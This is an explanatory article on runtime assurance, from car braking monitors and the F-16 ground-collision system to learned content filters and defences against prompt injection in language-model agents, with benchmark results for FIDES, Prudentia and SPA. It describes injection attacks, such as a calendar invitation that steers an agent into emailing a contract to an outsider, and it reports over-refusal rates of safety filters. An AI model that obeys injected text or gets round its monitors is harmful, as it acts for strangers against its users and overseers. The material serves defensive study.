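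The one direct comparison with AI agents comes from Chrome's developers. In a post about agents that operate the browser, Google explains that an agent has to work across websites, for example by reading a recipe on one and filling a shopping basket on another, so an attacker who took control of an unrestricted agent could use it to get around Site Isolation. Google's remedy applies the same principle to agents. For each task, a component that never sees untrusted web content decides which sites the agent may read from and which it may act on. The first release used a simpler version with a single list of sites for both reading and acting. Google expected to adjust the restrictions to reduce unnecessary friction for users, but the post doesn't include a figure comparable to Site Isolation's 9–13% memory overhead, such as the share of tasks that the restrictions prevent an agent from finishing.

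## A simple safety component that can overrule a complex one

Control engineers use a pattern called runtime assurance, in which a simple component can overrule a complex one while the system is running. For example, a neural network might steer a delivery robot while a much shorter program checks each command and takes over before the robot can leave the pavement. The engineers then have to prove that the short program and the manoeuvre it relies on are safe, but they don't have to prove anything about the neural network.

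Testing alone can rarely show that a complex controller is safe enough. The strictest standard in commercial aviation is less than one failure in a billion flight hours, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022). By the rule of three, showing that a controller meets this standard would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years, and the testing would have to start again after every update to the controller.

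### One cycle of a runtime assurance system

Many times a second, a car with runtime assurance would go through these steps:

1. The main controller reads the sensors and outputs a command, such as "accelerate at 2 m/s²". The main controller can be a neural network, a conventional program or a human driver.
2. The monitor predicts the car's position and speed after that command, and checks whether the backup controller could still avoid a collision from there.
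3. If it could, the switch passes the main controller's command to the engine unchanged.
4. If it could not, the switch sends the backup controller's command, such as full braking.

The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture. The monitor, the switch and usually the backup controller need proof or very thorough testing. All three can be simple because none of them has to drive well. The backup controller in the example cannot even reach a destination. Developers can also update or replace the main controller as often as they like without invalidating the proof.

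A designer must also decide when the main controller gets control back. If the switch returns control as soon as the danger has passed, it may flip between the two controllers several times a second, which wears out motors and alarms passengers. In early versions of Simplex, the main controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. Most newer designs return control only once the system is some distance from danger.

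### The allowed set and the safe set

The monitor's check depends on the difference between two sets of states. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state is the distance to the obstacle, d, and the speed, v. The allowed set contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment, which here means every state with d above zero. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 10 metres from a wall, is in the allowed set, although no brakes could stop it in time.

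The safe set is smaller. It contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the car in the allowed set from then on. A car that brakes at b metres per second squared needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so its safe set is

d ≥ v² / (2b).

If the car starts inside this set and brakes, it stays inside, because its stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the distance to the obstacle. Mathematicians call a set with this property forward invariant. This property allows a monitor that looks only a fraction of a second ahead to guarantee safety indefinitely, as long as it never lets the car leave the safe set.

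A safe set is always defined for a particular backup controller. Weaker brakes make the set smaller, and a backup controller that can steer around the obstacle makes it larger. The largest safe set that any controller could achieve is called the viability kernel.

One line of algebra gives the safe set for a car approaching a wall. For an aircraft with a dozen or more changing quantities, engineers can calculate a safe set in advance, but often only a cautious one that leaves out many safe states. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle and check that it ends somewhere safe. Simulation works better for complicated systems, but small errors in the sensor readings matter more the further ahead the monitor simulates.

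### Switching commands or adjusting them

A Simplex switch sends either the main controller's command or the backup controller's, so passengers may notice nothing until the car makes an emergency stop. A safety filter instead changes the main controller's command only as much as needed to satisfy a safety condition.

A common form of the condition uses the safety margin h, which for the car is d − v²/(2b). The filter lets the margin shrink, but only at a limited rate:

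dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The designer chooses the positive number α. For the car, the condition works out as a limit on the acceleration u, where negative values mean braking:

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

The following table applies both methods to a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s², with α set to 1 per second.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Simplex switch | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | No change | Allows up to 8 m/s² of acceleration |
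| 45 m | 20 m | No change | Allows no acceleration |
| 35 m | 10 m | No change | Brakes at 4 m/s² or more |
| 25 m | 0 m | Brakes at 8 m/s² | Brakes at 8 m/s² |

The filter acts more gently than the switch but much earlier. It makes the smallest change that meets its condition, but that condition is stricter than safety requires whenever the margin is above zero. For this reason, the filters were slightly more cautious than the switches in simulations by Hobbs and colleagues. A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly. With α at 2, the car may still coast at 35 metres.

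Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters to stop rapid switching. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) warns that near the edge of the safe set, small fluctuations can turn the filter's constraint on and off repeatedly, causing the same wear on the motors. A filter must also solve an optimization problem in every cycle, and for some kinds of motion nobody can guarantee that it will finish in time.

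### Fifteen metres of lost room

Hobbs and colleagues write that runtime assurance lets a designer "sidestep the common trade-off between performance and safety". The braking car is a good test of this claim.

If the engineers can be sure of braking at 8 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 20²/16 = 25 metres to stop. If wet roads and worn tyres mean they can be sure of only 5 m/s², the monitor must allow 20²/10 = 40 metres and intervene 15 metres earlier. On a dry road with good tyres, the car could have used those 15 metres safely, but it loses them because the monitor has no information about the condition of the brakes and the road.

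The same loss can appear as a lower speed. On a bend where the sensors see only 25 metres ahead, a car with 8 m/s² of assured braking may travel at 20 m/s, but a car with 5 m/s² must slow to 15.8 m/s. Other uncertainties increase the distance the car must keep clear. At 20 m/s, a monitor that checks ten times a second must add at least 2 metres for the distance covered between checks, and a position sensor with an error of up to 1 metre adds another metre.

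The engineers could keep the 15 metres by assuming better braking. If the road were wet, the car would then hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s, or 44 kilometres an hour. Changing the assumed braking rate therefore moves the car along its performance-safety frontier.

The claim is still partly right. Inside the safe set, the safety component does not limit how fast or cleverly the main controller can drive. Compared with a car that always uses a simple, proven controller, this design can perform much better at the same level of safety, so it shifts the frontier outward. A sensor that measured the grip of the road would shift it further. A smaller trade-off remains, and its size depends on how much the engineers know about the brakes, the road and the sensors.

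Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in the article. They use the size of the safe set as one measure of how much a safety component interferes, and they warn that adding one can increase a system's cost and complexity, the evidence it needs for certification, and the number of parts that can fail. They advise against the design if a simple controller could do the whole job, and say it may be an unnecessary complication if nothing critical depends on the system.

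Jäger and colleagues measured the effect of uncertainty on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They reversed the main controller's steering and recorded how far the robot strayed before the backup controller brought it back. In a simulation where the robot moved exactly as the equations predicted, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep it within the limit. The largest deviation in 4,000 runs was 0.98 metres, so the robot could use almost the whole permitted width.

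On the real robot, with slipping wheels and delayed motors, a one-step prediction let it stray by as much as 11.4 metres, far outside the limit. A ten-step prediction kept it within the limit in most set-ups, but only a 15-step prediction did so in all of them. The largest deviation was then 0.68 metres, so the outer third of the permitted width went unused, much like the 15 metres in the braking example. Each set-up was tested with only about five to ten deliberate faults, so the results are better evidence that the short predictions fail than that the long one always works.

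Better backup controllers let the robot regain some of its lost room to move. With both a slow controller that had a larger safe set and a fast one that recovered more quickly available, the simulated robot could stray an average of 0.44 metres before the switch intervened, compared with 0.41 or 0.39 metres with only one of them. While the robot was driving, the monitor used an average of 0.03 milliseconds and a maximum of 4.1 milliseconds of computing time in each 50-millisecond cycle. Most of the computation was done beforehand, when a laptop took about 100 minutes to calculate the safe set for each backup controller.

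### The F-16's ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a runtime assurance system on the F-16 fighter, has been saving pilots since the US Air Force introduced it in late 2014. The pilot is the main controller. The system continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. Just before it would be too late to recover, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

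According to Air Force statistics on Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilots may be distracted, disoriented or unconscious. In May 2016, a student flying over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

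The system's developers ranked its requirements in an unexpected order. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's magazine, explains them:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft uncontrollable, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, use weapons and fly in close formation without interruptions.
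3. Prevent collisions.

Because preventing collisions is its lowest priority, the system is designed to stay inactive in some situations. It does not activate during landings or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. If it activated with a faulty navigation unit, for instance, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

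To apply the second requirement, the developers defined interference using the "time available", which is the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less time available than that, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation does not count as a nuisance. During the student's dive, the aircraft was falling by more than 900 feet a second on average, so it fell about 1,400 feet in 1.5 seconds.

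No single safety margin suited every mission, so pilots can choose between two protection levels. "Norm" has adequate margins for most flying, while "min" reduces the margins for low-level flight and gives less protection. This lets the person who knows the mission choose the trade-off between performance and safety.

The developers worried about how pilots would react to false alarms, which are recoveries triggered when no collision is imminent. In a study of pilots' attitudes, one pilot predicted that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The system can't prevent crashes when it is off, so a monitor tuned to catch more dangers could prevent fewer crashes if it also raises more false alarms.

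Suppose one version of such a system prevents 98% of collisions when it is on, but false alarms lead a fifth of pilots to switch it off, so it prevents about 78% overall. A less sensitive version that prevents 90% and that every pilot leaves on would do better. These figures are invented, but they show why the order of the requirements makes sense. The balance is different for a lift door, because reopening for no reason does little harm, while closing on a passenger can injure them.

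The Air Force Research Laboratory tested 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure before the system entered service. If these were independent trials, they would support a failure rate below about 0.2%. According to Shapiro, the Air Force had confirmed four saves by May 2016 and expected the system to save 10 lives and 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life.

The latest count on Lockheed Martin's page is 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved, already more lives than the Air Force expected. The page is undated and parts of it were written before June 2019, so the true total may be higher. Photo captions from this spring in the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describe continuing upgrades but give no new total. A count of saves also leaves out unnecessary recoveries and the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

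### Controllers that learn

A neural network that has learned to drive or fly is a natural candidate for runtime assurance, because nobody can check all its possible behaviour in advance. Jäger and colleagues tried this with a network that had learned to steer their robot by imitating a human driver. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The network did nearly all the driving, and the backup controller intervened about once per run, for about a second at most. The experiment did not include runs in which the network drove alone, so it cannot show how many violations the safety component prevented.

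*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the safety component to improve the network as well as to restrain it. Whenever the backup controller takes over, the network keeps outputting commands, but the system does not carry them out. A simulation predicts what each command would have done, and the network learns from the result, with a large penalty for any command that would have taken the system out of the safe set.

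One of their tests used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The monitor applied the braking rule from the car example. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needed 0.2 metres to stop, and the designers added 0.2 metres of clearance and 0.01 metres for the gaps between sensors. The backup controller therefore took over at 0.41 metres from an obstacle, and the network got control back at 0.81 metres.

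The backup controller intervened in 456 of 10,000 journeys. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without protection from 1,000 starting points. Before the extra training, it left the safe set on 100 journeys and reached the target on 865. Afterwards, it left the safe set on 8 and reached the target on 970. The network became both safer and more successful, but it still needed the safety component because of the 8 remaining failures.

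The other main test, a simulated artificial pancreas, had a less powerful backup. The device delivers insulin to people with diabetes, and too much insulin can lower blood sugar dangerously. The backup controller can only stop the pump, not remove insulin from the body, so the monitor must intervene while the insulin already delivered is still harmless. A deliberately undertrained network left the safe set in all 1,000 test runs, but after 61 more updates it did so in none.

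Runtime assurance can also protect a system while a network learns by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The safety component, then called a shield, replaces dangerous actions with safe ones, so a robot can practise without breaking itself. But the network may come to depend on the shield.

Phan and colleagues showed this with a simulated pendulum that a neural network had to keep upright. In one version, a shield replaced each dangerous command during training, and the network learned only from the replacement. In another, the network received a penalty for the dangerous command, and the backup controller then ended the attempt safely. After a million training steps, the researchers removed the protection and tested each network from 1,000 starting points.

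| Training method | Tests in which the network left the safe set | Average steps completed, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Shield replaces dangerous commands | 1,000 of 1,000 | About 15 |
| Penalty for dangerous commands | 0 of 1,000 | 500 |

The result was the same with both learning algorithms tested. A network doesn't learn to avoid mistakes if it never experiences their consequences. These results are strong evidence, at least on one small task, against removing a shield after training, but not against using one. A developer could combine a shield with penalties and leave the shield in place. The penalised network also isn't guaranteed to be safe, since 1,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

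The main obstacle to using Simplex more widely is that engineers cannot always find a backup controller that they can prove safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that does not need this proof. The monitor always stores a complete plan that it has already checked, such as "brake until the car stops, then stay there". In each cycle, the main controller proposes a command, and the backup controller proposes a plan that begins with that command and ends in a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely. If the new plan passes the monitor's check, it replaces the stored one and the system carries out its first step. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next step of the stored plan.

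The proof of safety is that the system starts with a safe plan and the monitor only ever replaces it with another safe plan, so the system always has one to follow. Engineers don't have to prove that either controller is correct, but they do have to show that the monitor is correct and that its model accurately describes how the system moves and what could disturb it.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The backup controller used collision-avoidance neural networks designed for two aircraft at a time.

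| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex (limit 1,500 feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone forced much larger detours. Black-Box Simplex stayed close to the direct routes because it intervened only when necessary. The safety component improved performance here, mainly by replacing an overcautious one. However, the simulations contained no wind or sensor errors, and the half-foot margin with 15 aircraft would offer little protection in real flight. Computing time may also be a problem. A laptop could simulate one aircraft 55 times faster than real time, but simulating 15 one after another would reduce that to less than four times.

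### Why language agents lose the guarantees

Developers would like similar protection for agents built on language models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) describes the general principle as separating capability from authority. A powerful model may propose anything, but it has authority to act only while a monitor can confirm that the conditions for safety hold. The paper is a research agenda for robots, drones and vehicles, where a monitor can measure much more, such as position and speed, than it can for an office agent.

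| | Car approaching an obstacle | Agent paying a company's invoices |
|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | Accounts, messages, contracts and what people intended |
| Allowed set | Distance above zero | No payment that the company does not owe |
| Prediction | Braking equation | No reliable equation |
| Backup action | Brake | Pause and ask a person |

The first difficulty is that the monitor cannot always determine whether the present state is in the allowed set, let alone a future one. For example, whether a payment is owed may depend on a phone call that left no record. Zheng and colleagues point out that even in machines, some properties that engineers can prove at the design stage cannot be monitored in operation, because they depend on hidden physical quantities or future behaviour, or would take too long to check.

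The safe set is harder still, because it requires a backup action that works from every state in the set. Pausing is often a good choice for an office agent, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave both copies unusable. Pausing cannot take back an email that has been sent. Nobody can prove that a state will remain safe, either, because there is no equation for what customers, suppliers and other programs will do next.

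*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a draft white paper from the company Refiant and Imperial College London, proposes a way to evaluate the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. A model can correctly diagnose a cooling failure in a chemical reactor and still recommend an action that breaks a procedure or relies on a faulty sensor, so the evaluation judges the proposed action separately from the diagnosis.

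Each proposal must pass five checks, which cover the form of the record, the evidence, the hazard, permission and procedure, and the simulated physical consequences. Failing any one of them disqualifies the proposal, however well it does on the others. The model's permissions can shrink during an emergency, but a claim in its output that it needs more cannot expand them.

Misra and colleagues also accept "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as correct answers when the evidence is poor or the model lacks permission to act. These are the closest equivalents to braking, but they are weaker, because a reactor that has lost its cooling may keep getting hotter while the operators discuss what to do. The evaluation therefore covers a minimum period into the future, which the model cannot shorten to hide delayed harm.

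The white paper states that this method does not inherit the formal guarantees of runtime assurance. The method evaluates proposed actions but does not control a plant. People write the rules for each plant, so the rules can be wrong or incomplete. A pass means only that one proposed action satisfied one version of those rules. The first release covers a reactor and a distillation column, which is too little to show that the approach would work across industry.

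A monitor can guarantee that some rules are followed if they are narrow enough. For example, it can enforce "no payment above 500 euros without a manager's approval" with certainty if every payment has to pass through it. Rules about which data may influence which actions can be equally exact. But enforcing a rule doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since an agent that keeps every payment below 500 euros can still pay the wrong supplier repeatedly.

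### Monitors and learned content filters

Many harms that worry language model developers can't be defined by an exact rule. For example, no formula separates a chemistry lesson from instructions for a weapon. Developers therefore train a second model, called a learned content filter, to estimate how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful, and they block any that score above a threshold. Like a monitor, the filter can overrule a more capable component. Engineers can prove that a monitor enforces its rule as long as their assumptions hold, but developers can only measure how often a filter makes mistakes.

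Setting the threshold again means choosing between false alarms and missed detections, because lowering it blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that the latest version of its Constitutional Classifiers filters refused about 0.05% of harmless requests and added about 1% to the computing needed to run the model. The first version, a year earlier, had raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing by almost 24%.

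Much of the saving came from a design change. A check that uses very little compute now screens every conversation by reading the model's internal signals, and only suspicious conversations go to a filter that uses more compute. The new version does far better than the old one on both measures.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one harmless request in 2,000, or 500 a day for a service that receives a million such requests daily. The refusals will probably affect some users more than others. A biology teacher is more likely to meet them than someone asking for a recipe, because the filter screens for subjects the teacher discusses every day. Unlike pilots, who can switch off Auto GCAS, users cannot switch off the filter, but they can use a competitor's model that has none.

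## Agents that keep untrusted text away from actions

Several defences against prompt injection depend on exact rules about which data may influence which actions. The attack works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an agent's prompt contains both the user's task and emails and web pages that may come from strangers.

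Suppose an office worker asks an agent to email today's calendar to the manager. Anyone who knows the worker's address can send a calendar invitation, so one of today's entries may contain a stranger's text. When the agent reads the calendar, that text enters the same prompt as the worker's request. If the model treats it as an instruction, the stranger can use every tool the agent has, for example to find a contract in the mailbox and send it to an outside address. The danger depends on both outside text and powerful tools, because a stranger has no way to instruct an agent that reads only its owner's requests, and an agent without tools can at worst mislead its owner.

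Developers can train models to ignore such instructions or add filters to detect them. Both make attacks less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that they fail, as the tailored attacks of Nasr and colleagues showed. Asking the user to confirm every action is also unreliable. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired people approve unsafe actions, and that even an attentive person can miss data hidden in an email as non-printing characters.

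These design patterns are meant for models that remain vulnerable to prompt injection. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action, meaning one that could harm the system or its surroundings. This restriction must also cover the agent's replies, because a link in a reply can carry private data to an attacker's server. The protection comes from outside the model, which nobody can verify, just as a monitor can protect a system by overruling an unverified controller.

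A looser approach lets the agent read everything but checks each action it proposes. According to *Trident* (2026), an injection can still influence which of the permitted actions the agent takes, and most of these systems don't limit that influence.

### Six ways to apply the principle

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, presented here roughly from strictest to most permissive. However, map-reduce restricts data more than plan-then-execute does, and context minimisation addresses a different source of attack.

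In an action selector, the model only picks from a list of ready-made actions, such as "email the calendar for [date] to [contact]", and fills in the blanks from the worker's request. Ordinary software then copies the calendar into an email, and the model never sees the result. The stranger's text still reaches the manager as part of the calendar, but it cannot influence the model's decisions. The agent cannot do anything outside the list, such as summarising the day. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that an assistant that searches a user's files would lose most of the benefit of a language model under this pattern.

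In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted material. Here the plan is to read today's calendar and then send an email to the manager's address. The invitation cannot add a third step or change the address, because the agent fixed both before it opened the calendar. But the model writes the message after reading the invitation, so the stranger can still influence what it says. The manager might receive a calendar with a meeting missing, or a request that appears to come from the worker to approve a payment.

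The protection also depends on how specific the plan is. If the plan lists only "search for files" and "move files", an injection can make the agent move confidential files to a public network drive without departing from the plan. And a fixed list of actions cannot handle a request whose next step depends on what the agent reads, such as "if I have a free hour today, ask my manager for a meeting".

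The map-reduce pattern prevents one malicious item from affecting the others. For example, a system might email a manager a list of a worker's appointments. A separate model without tools reads each calendar entry and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no to "is this a work appointment?" Ordinary software then emails the entries marked yes. A malicious invitation can affect whether it is included in the list, but it cannot hide the worker's other meetings. Similarly, a dishonest applicant could raise their own CV's score in a hiring system but not lower a rival's. The pattern does not suit tasks that require reading all the items together, such as describing how the day's meetings relate.

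The software developer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and uses tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads all untrusted text. The privileged model handles that text only through named variables, whose contents it never sees. For example, it can request a calendar and receive only a variable name, such as CALENDAR_1. It then has the quarantined model remove private appointments and receives a second variable name. Finally, it has ordinary software email the second variable's contents to a manager.

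This pattern allows free-form rewriting, but the quarantined model can still tamper with the message. It can also include any private information it has received in its output, which may become the input of another isolated agent. The recipient is safe only if the address comes from a trusted source. If the privileged model asks the quarantined one to find the address in an email, whoever wrote that email may choose the recipient. The privileged model also cannot carry out a request such as "do whatever today's invitations ask", because it never sees their contents.

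In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes a complete program before the agent opens anything. The program can contain loops, conditions and calls to quarantined models, so it can handle requests such as "email the organiser of every meeting after 3 p.m." Software can also check the whole program before it runs. An injection cannot rewrite the program, but it can still alter the message text and any value that a condition depends on. If the agent finds something the program does not cover, it cannot respond to it.

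The protection can fail if the program the model writes is too general. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, switched off the policy checks in CaMeL, an agent of this type, and asked it to follow the instructions in a file. The model wrote a program with a command for each of its tools, so whoever controlled the file could choose which tools to run.

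Context minimisation protects against injections in the user's own request, such as text the worker has pasted from a malicious web page. The system translates the request into actions and then deletes the original wording, so the pasted text cannot influence how the model writes the email. It can still influence the translation. The agent also loses any detail that the translation left out, such as a request to keep the email short.

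### Labels for trust and secrecy

In several of these patterns, untrusted text cannot choose an action but can still supply its details. Information-flow control can prevent this by labelling data and checking the labels before each action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues used it to build an agent called FIDES at Microsoft, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

An integrity label records whether an untrusted party could have influenced the data, and a secrecy label records who may read it. When a text draws on two sources, x and y, it receives the more restrictive label of each kind:

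integrity(text) = the lower of integrity(x) and integrity(y)

readers(text) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the worker, an assistant and the manager may read the calendar, and the worker, the assistant and the payroll office may read a salary file. Only the worker and the assistant may read text based on both. A summary of an untrusted invitation is also untrusted, however harmless it looks, so an attacker cannot make text trusted by having a model rewrite it.

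FIDES gives the model's answer the combined label of everything in the prompt, because it is hard to tell which part influenced the answer. Once the planning model has read one untrusted invitation, FIDES therefore treats every action it proposes as untrusted.

Ordinary software compares the labels with a fixed policy before each action. One common rule permits a consequential action only if the model chose it based on a trusted prompt. Another permits the agent to send data only to people who may read it. With the second rule alone, the stranger might still trigger an email, but not one that sends the calendar to an outsider.

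In the calendar example, a simple agent would read the invitation into its prompt, and the first rule would block the email to the manager. FIDES instead hides untrusted data in variables, as in the dual-model pattern, and leaves trusted data visible. This keeps the agent's prompt trusted, so it can send the email if the policy requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message. A policy that also required a trusted message would protect the email's text, but it would block this email.

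FIDES can also let the planning model see very short answers. If the worker asks the agent to warn the manager about any meeting conflicts, a quarantined model can read the calendar and answer yes or no. A malicious invitation might cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no is too short to carry an instruction.

Labels can miss information that an agent reveals through its decisions. Garby and colleagues adapt a classic computer security example in which a program leaks whether a bank customer is rich. In a simplified version, the program sets "rich" to true, then changes it to false only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes "rich" never runs. A monitor that adds labels only as lines run therefore leaves "rich" marked as public, although its value depends on the secret balance.

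Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak because preventing it would essentially stop the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret. Garby and colleagues instead designed a small programming language with a computer-checked proof that its labels track such decisions too, even in programs that the model writes. The proof does not rule out an observer learning something from whether a program finishes.

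All these guarantees depend on correct labels and policies. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) discusses a rule that allows a bank transfer only if the recipient comes from the user's original request. The rule blocks some legitimate payments, and an injection could still increase the amount of a permitted one. Writing a separate policy for every task would be more precise but take more work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proposes testing whether an injection can reveal anything more than the same task reveals without one.

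### The cost in completed tasks

Many studies of these defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues ran each task five times with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column is the simple average of the four settings.

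| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent with the same checks, but its success rate is about 34 percentage points lower than the unrestricted agent's. About 24 of those points come from hiding text in variables, which GPT-4o often handled badly, and the rest come from the checks. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, hiding text reduced task success by only 6.3 points. Better models can therefore recover much of the loss from hiding text, but they cannot complete a task that the policy forbids.

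Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES, but none succeeded against either once checks were added. Two choices by Costa and colleagues made that result easier to achieve. They labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company would not know in advance where attacks will appear. They also excluded attacks that changed a text without redirecting the agent or leaking secrets, which would include an altered message to the manager.

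### Counting human approvals

Many commercial agents ask a person to approve consequential actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this made earlier comparisons of protected and unprotected agents unfair. Protected agents had to finish their tasks without any approvals, while unprotected ones could act as if a person had approved everything. They therefore also counted approvals, and designed an agent, Prudentia, to need fewer of them. Prudentia builds on FIDES, but its planning model is given the policy and can avoid reading untrusted text that it does not need.

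Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. But the user then vouches for the whole email, so overlooking one malicious line could have worse consequences than wrongly approving one action.

The February 2026 study tested four agents on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, with five runs each. These are the results with GPT-5. The last column counts the approvals needed across all completed tasks.

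| Agent | Completed without approval | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic, with label checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia needed about one approval for every 11 completed tasks, compared with about three for every four tasks with the basic agent. No people took part in the test. Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would approve the legitimate ones and stop any attack. People might pay more attention to each request if there were fewer of them, but the study did not test this.

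The improvement also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals while FIDES needed only 7.8, and FIDES completed more tasks without any approvals. Prudentia's tasks with GPT-4o also cost about four to ten times as much as those of the basic agent with label checks, though still only about 4 to 6 cents each.

On some tasks, the protection reduced neither success nor autonomy. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments or upvote posts on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Across its 84 test cases, attacks diverted the basic agent between 15% and 61% of the time, depending on the model and the site. No attack diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model. Its planning model did not need to read the posts, so hiding them removed a distraction.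 But WASP has only two kinds of legitimate task, and neither requires the agent to act on what a post contains.

### A stricter check in SPA

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tested a stricter design with gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. SPA writes a complete plan and checks all its labels before the first tool runs. If the plan fails this check, the task ends. Girrens and Wang allowed no second attempt because a model that could keep revising a rejected plan might eventually find an unsafe one that passed.

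Turning on the label checks reduced task success from 53.0% to 29.0% on the 97 tasks without attacks. In 949 attacked runs, it reduced the attack success rate from 0.4% to 0.0%. The checks stopped about 53% of all runs, usually because the plan used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data. Many legitimate tasks use untrusted data this way. For example, an agent paying an invoice has to use the account number on it.

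The reduction in attacks looks small because SPA without label checks already used a fixed plan, which stopped all but four of the 949 attacks. All four involved the same banking task. On these figures, even if every task is attacked, the checks are worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than 60 times as much harm as a completed task does good. If only one task in 100 is attacked, the harm must be more than 6,000 times the good. A large fraudulent transfer might do that much harm, but a misleading calendar email probably would not.

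This calculation may undervalue the checks. Most of the benchmark's attacks are instructions to use certain tools, which a fixed plan resists well. Label checks also cover attacks that contain no instructions, such as an invoice with the attacker's account number, and attacks that use the agent's memory. For example, an agent might save that invoice one day and be asked to pay it the next. SPA stores the label with the invoice and shows the planning model only a description of what it has stored.

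To test memory, Girrens and Wang split the AgentDojo tasks into several requests. The checks again reduced task success, from 62.5% to 35.3%, while attack success fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. With the label checks off, letting the planning model read stored data raised task success by only 3.4 points and increased attack success to 0.6%. They acknowledge that the benchmark's attacks are a weak test of memory, so the low attack success rates do not show that letting the model read stored data is safe.

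### Why these results do not form one frontier

FIDES completed 50% of tasks and SPA completed 29%, with no successful attacks on either. These results aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different models, and changing the model alone made a large difference to FIDES's results.

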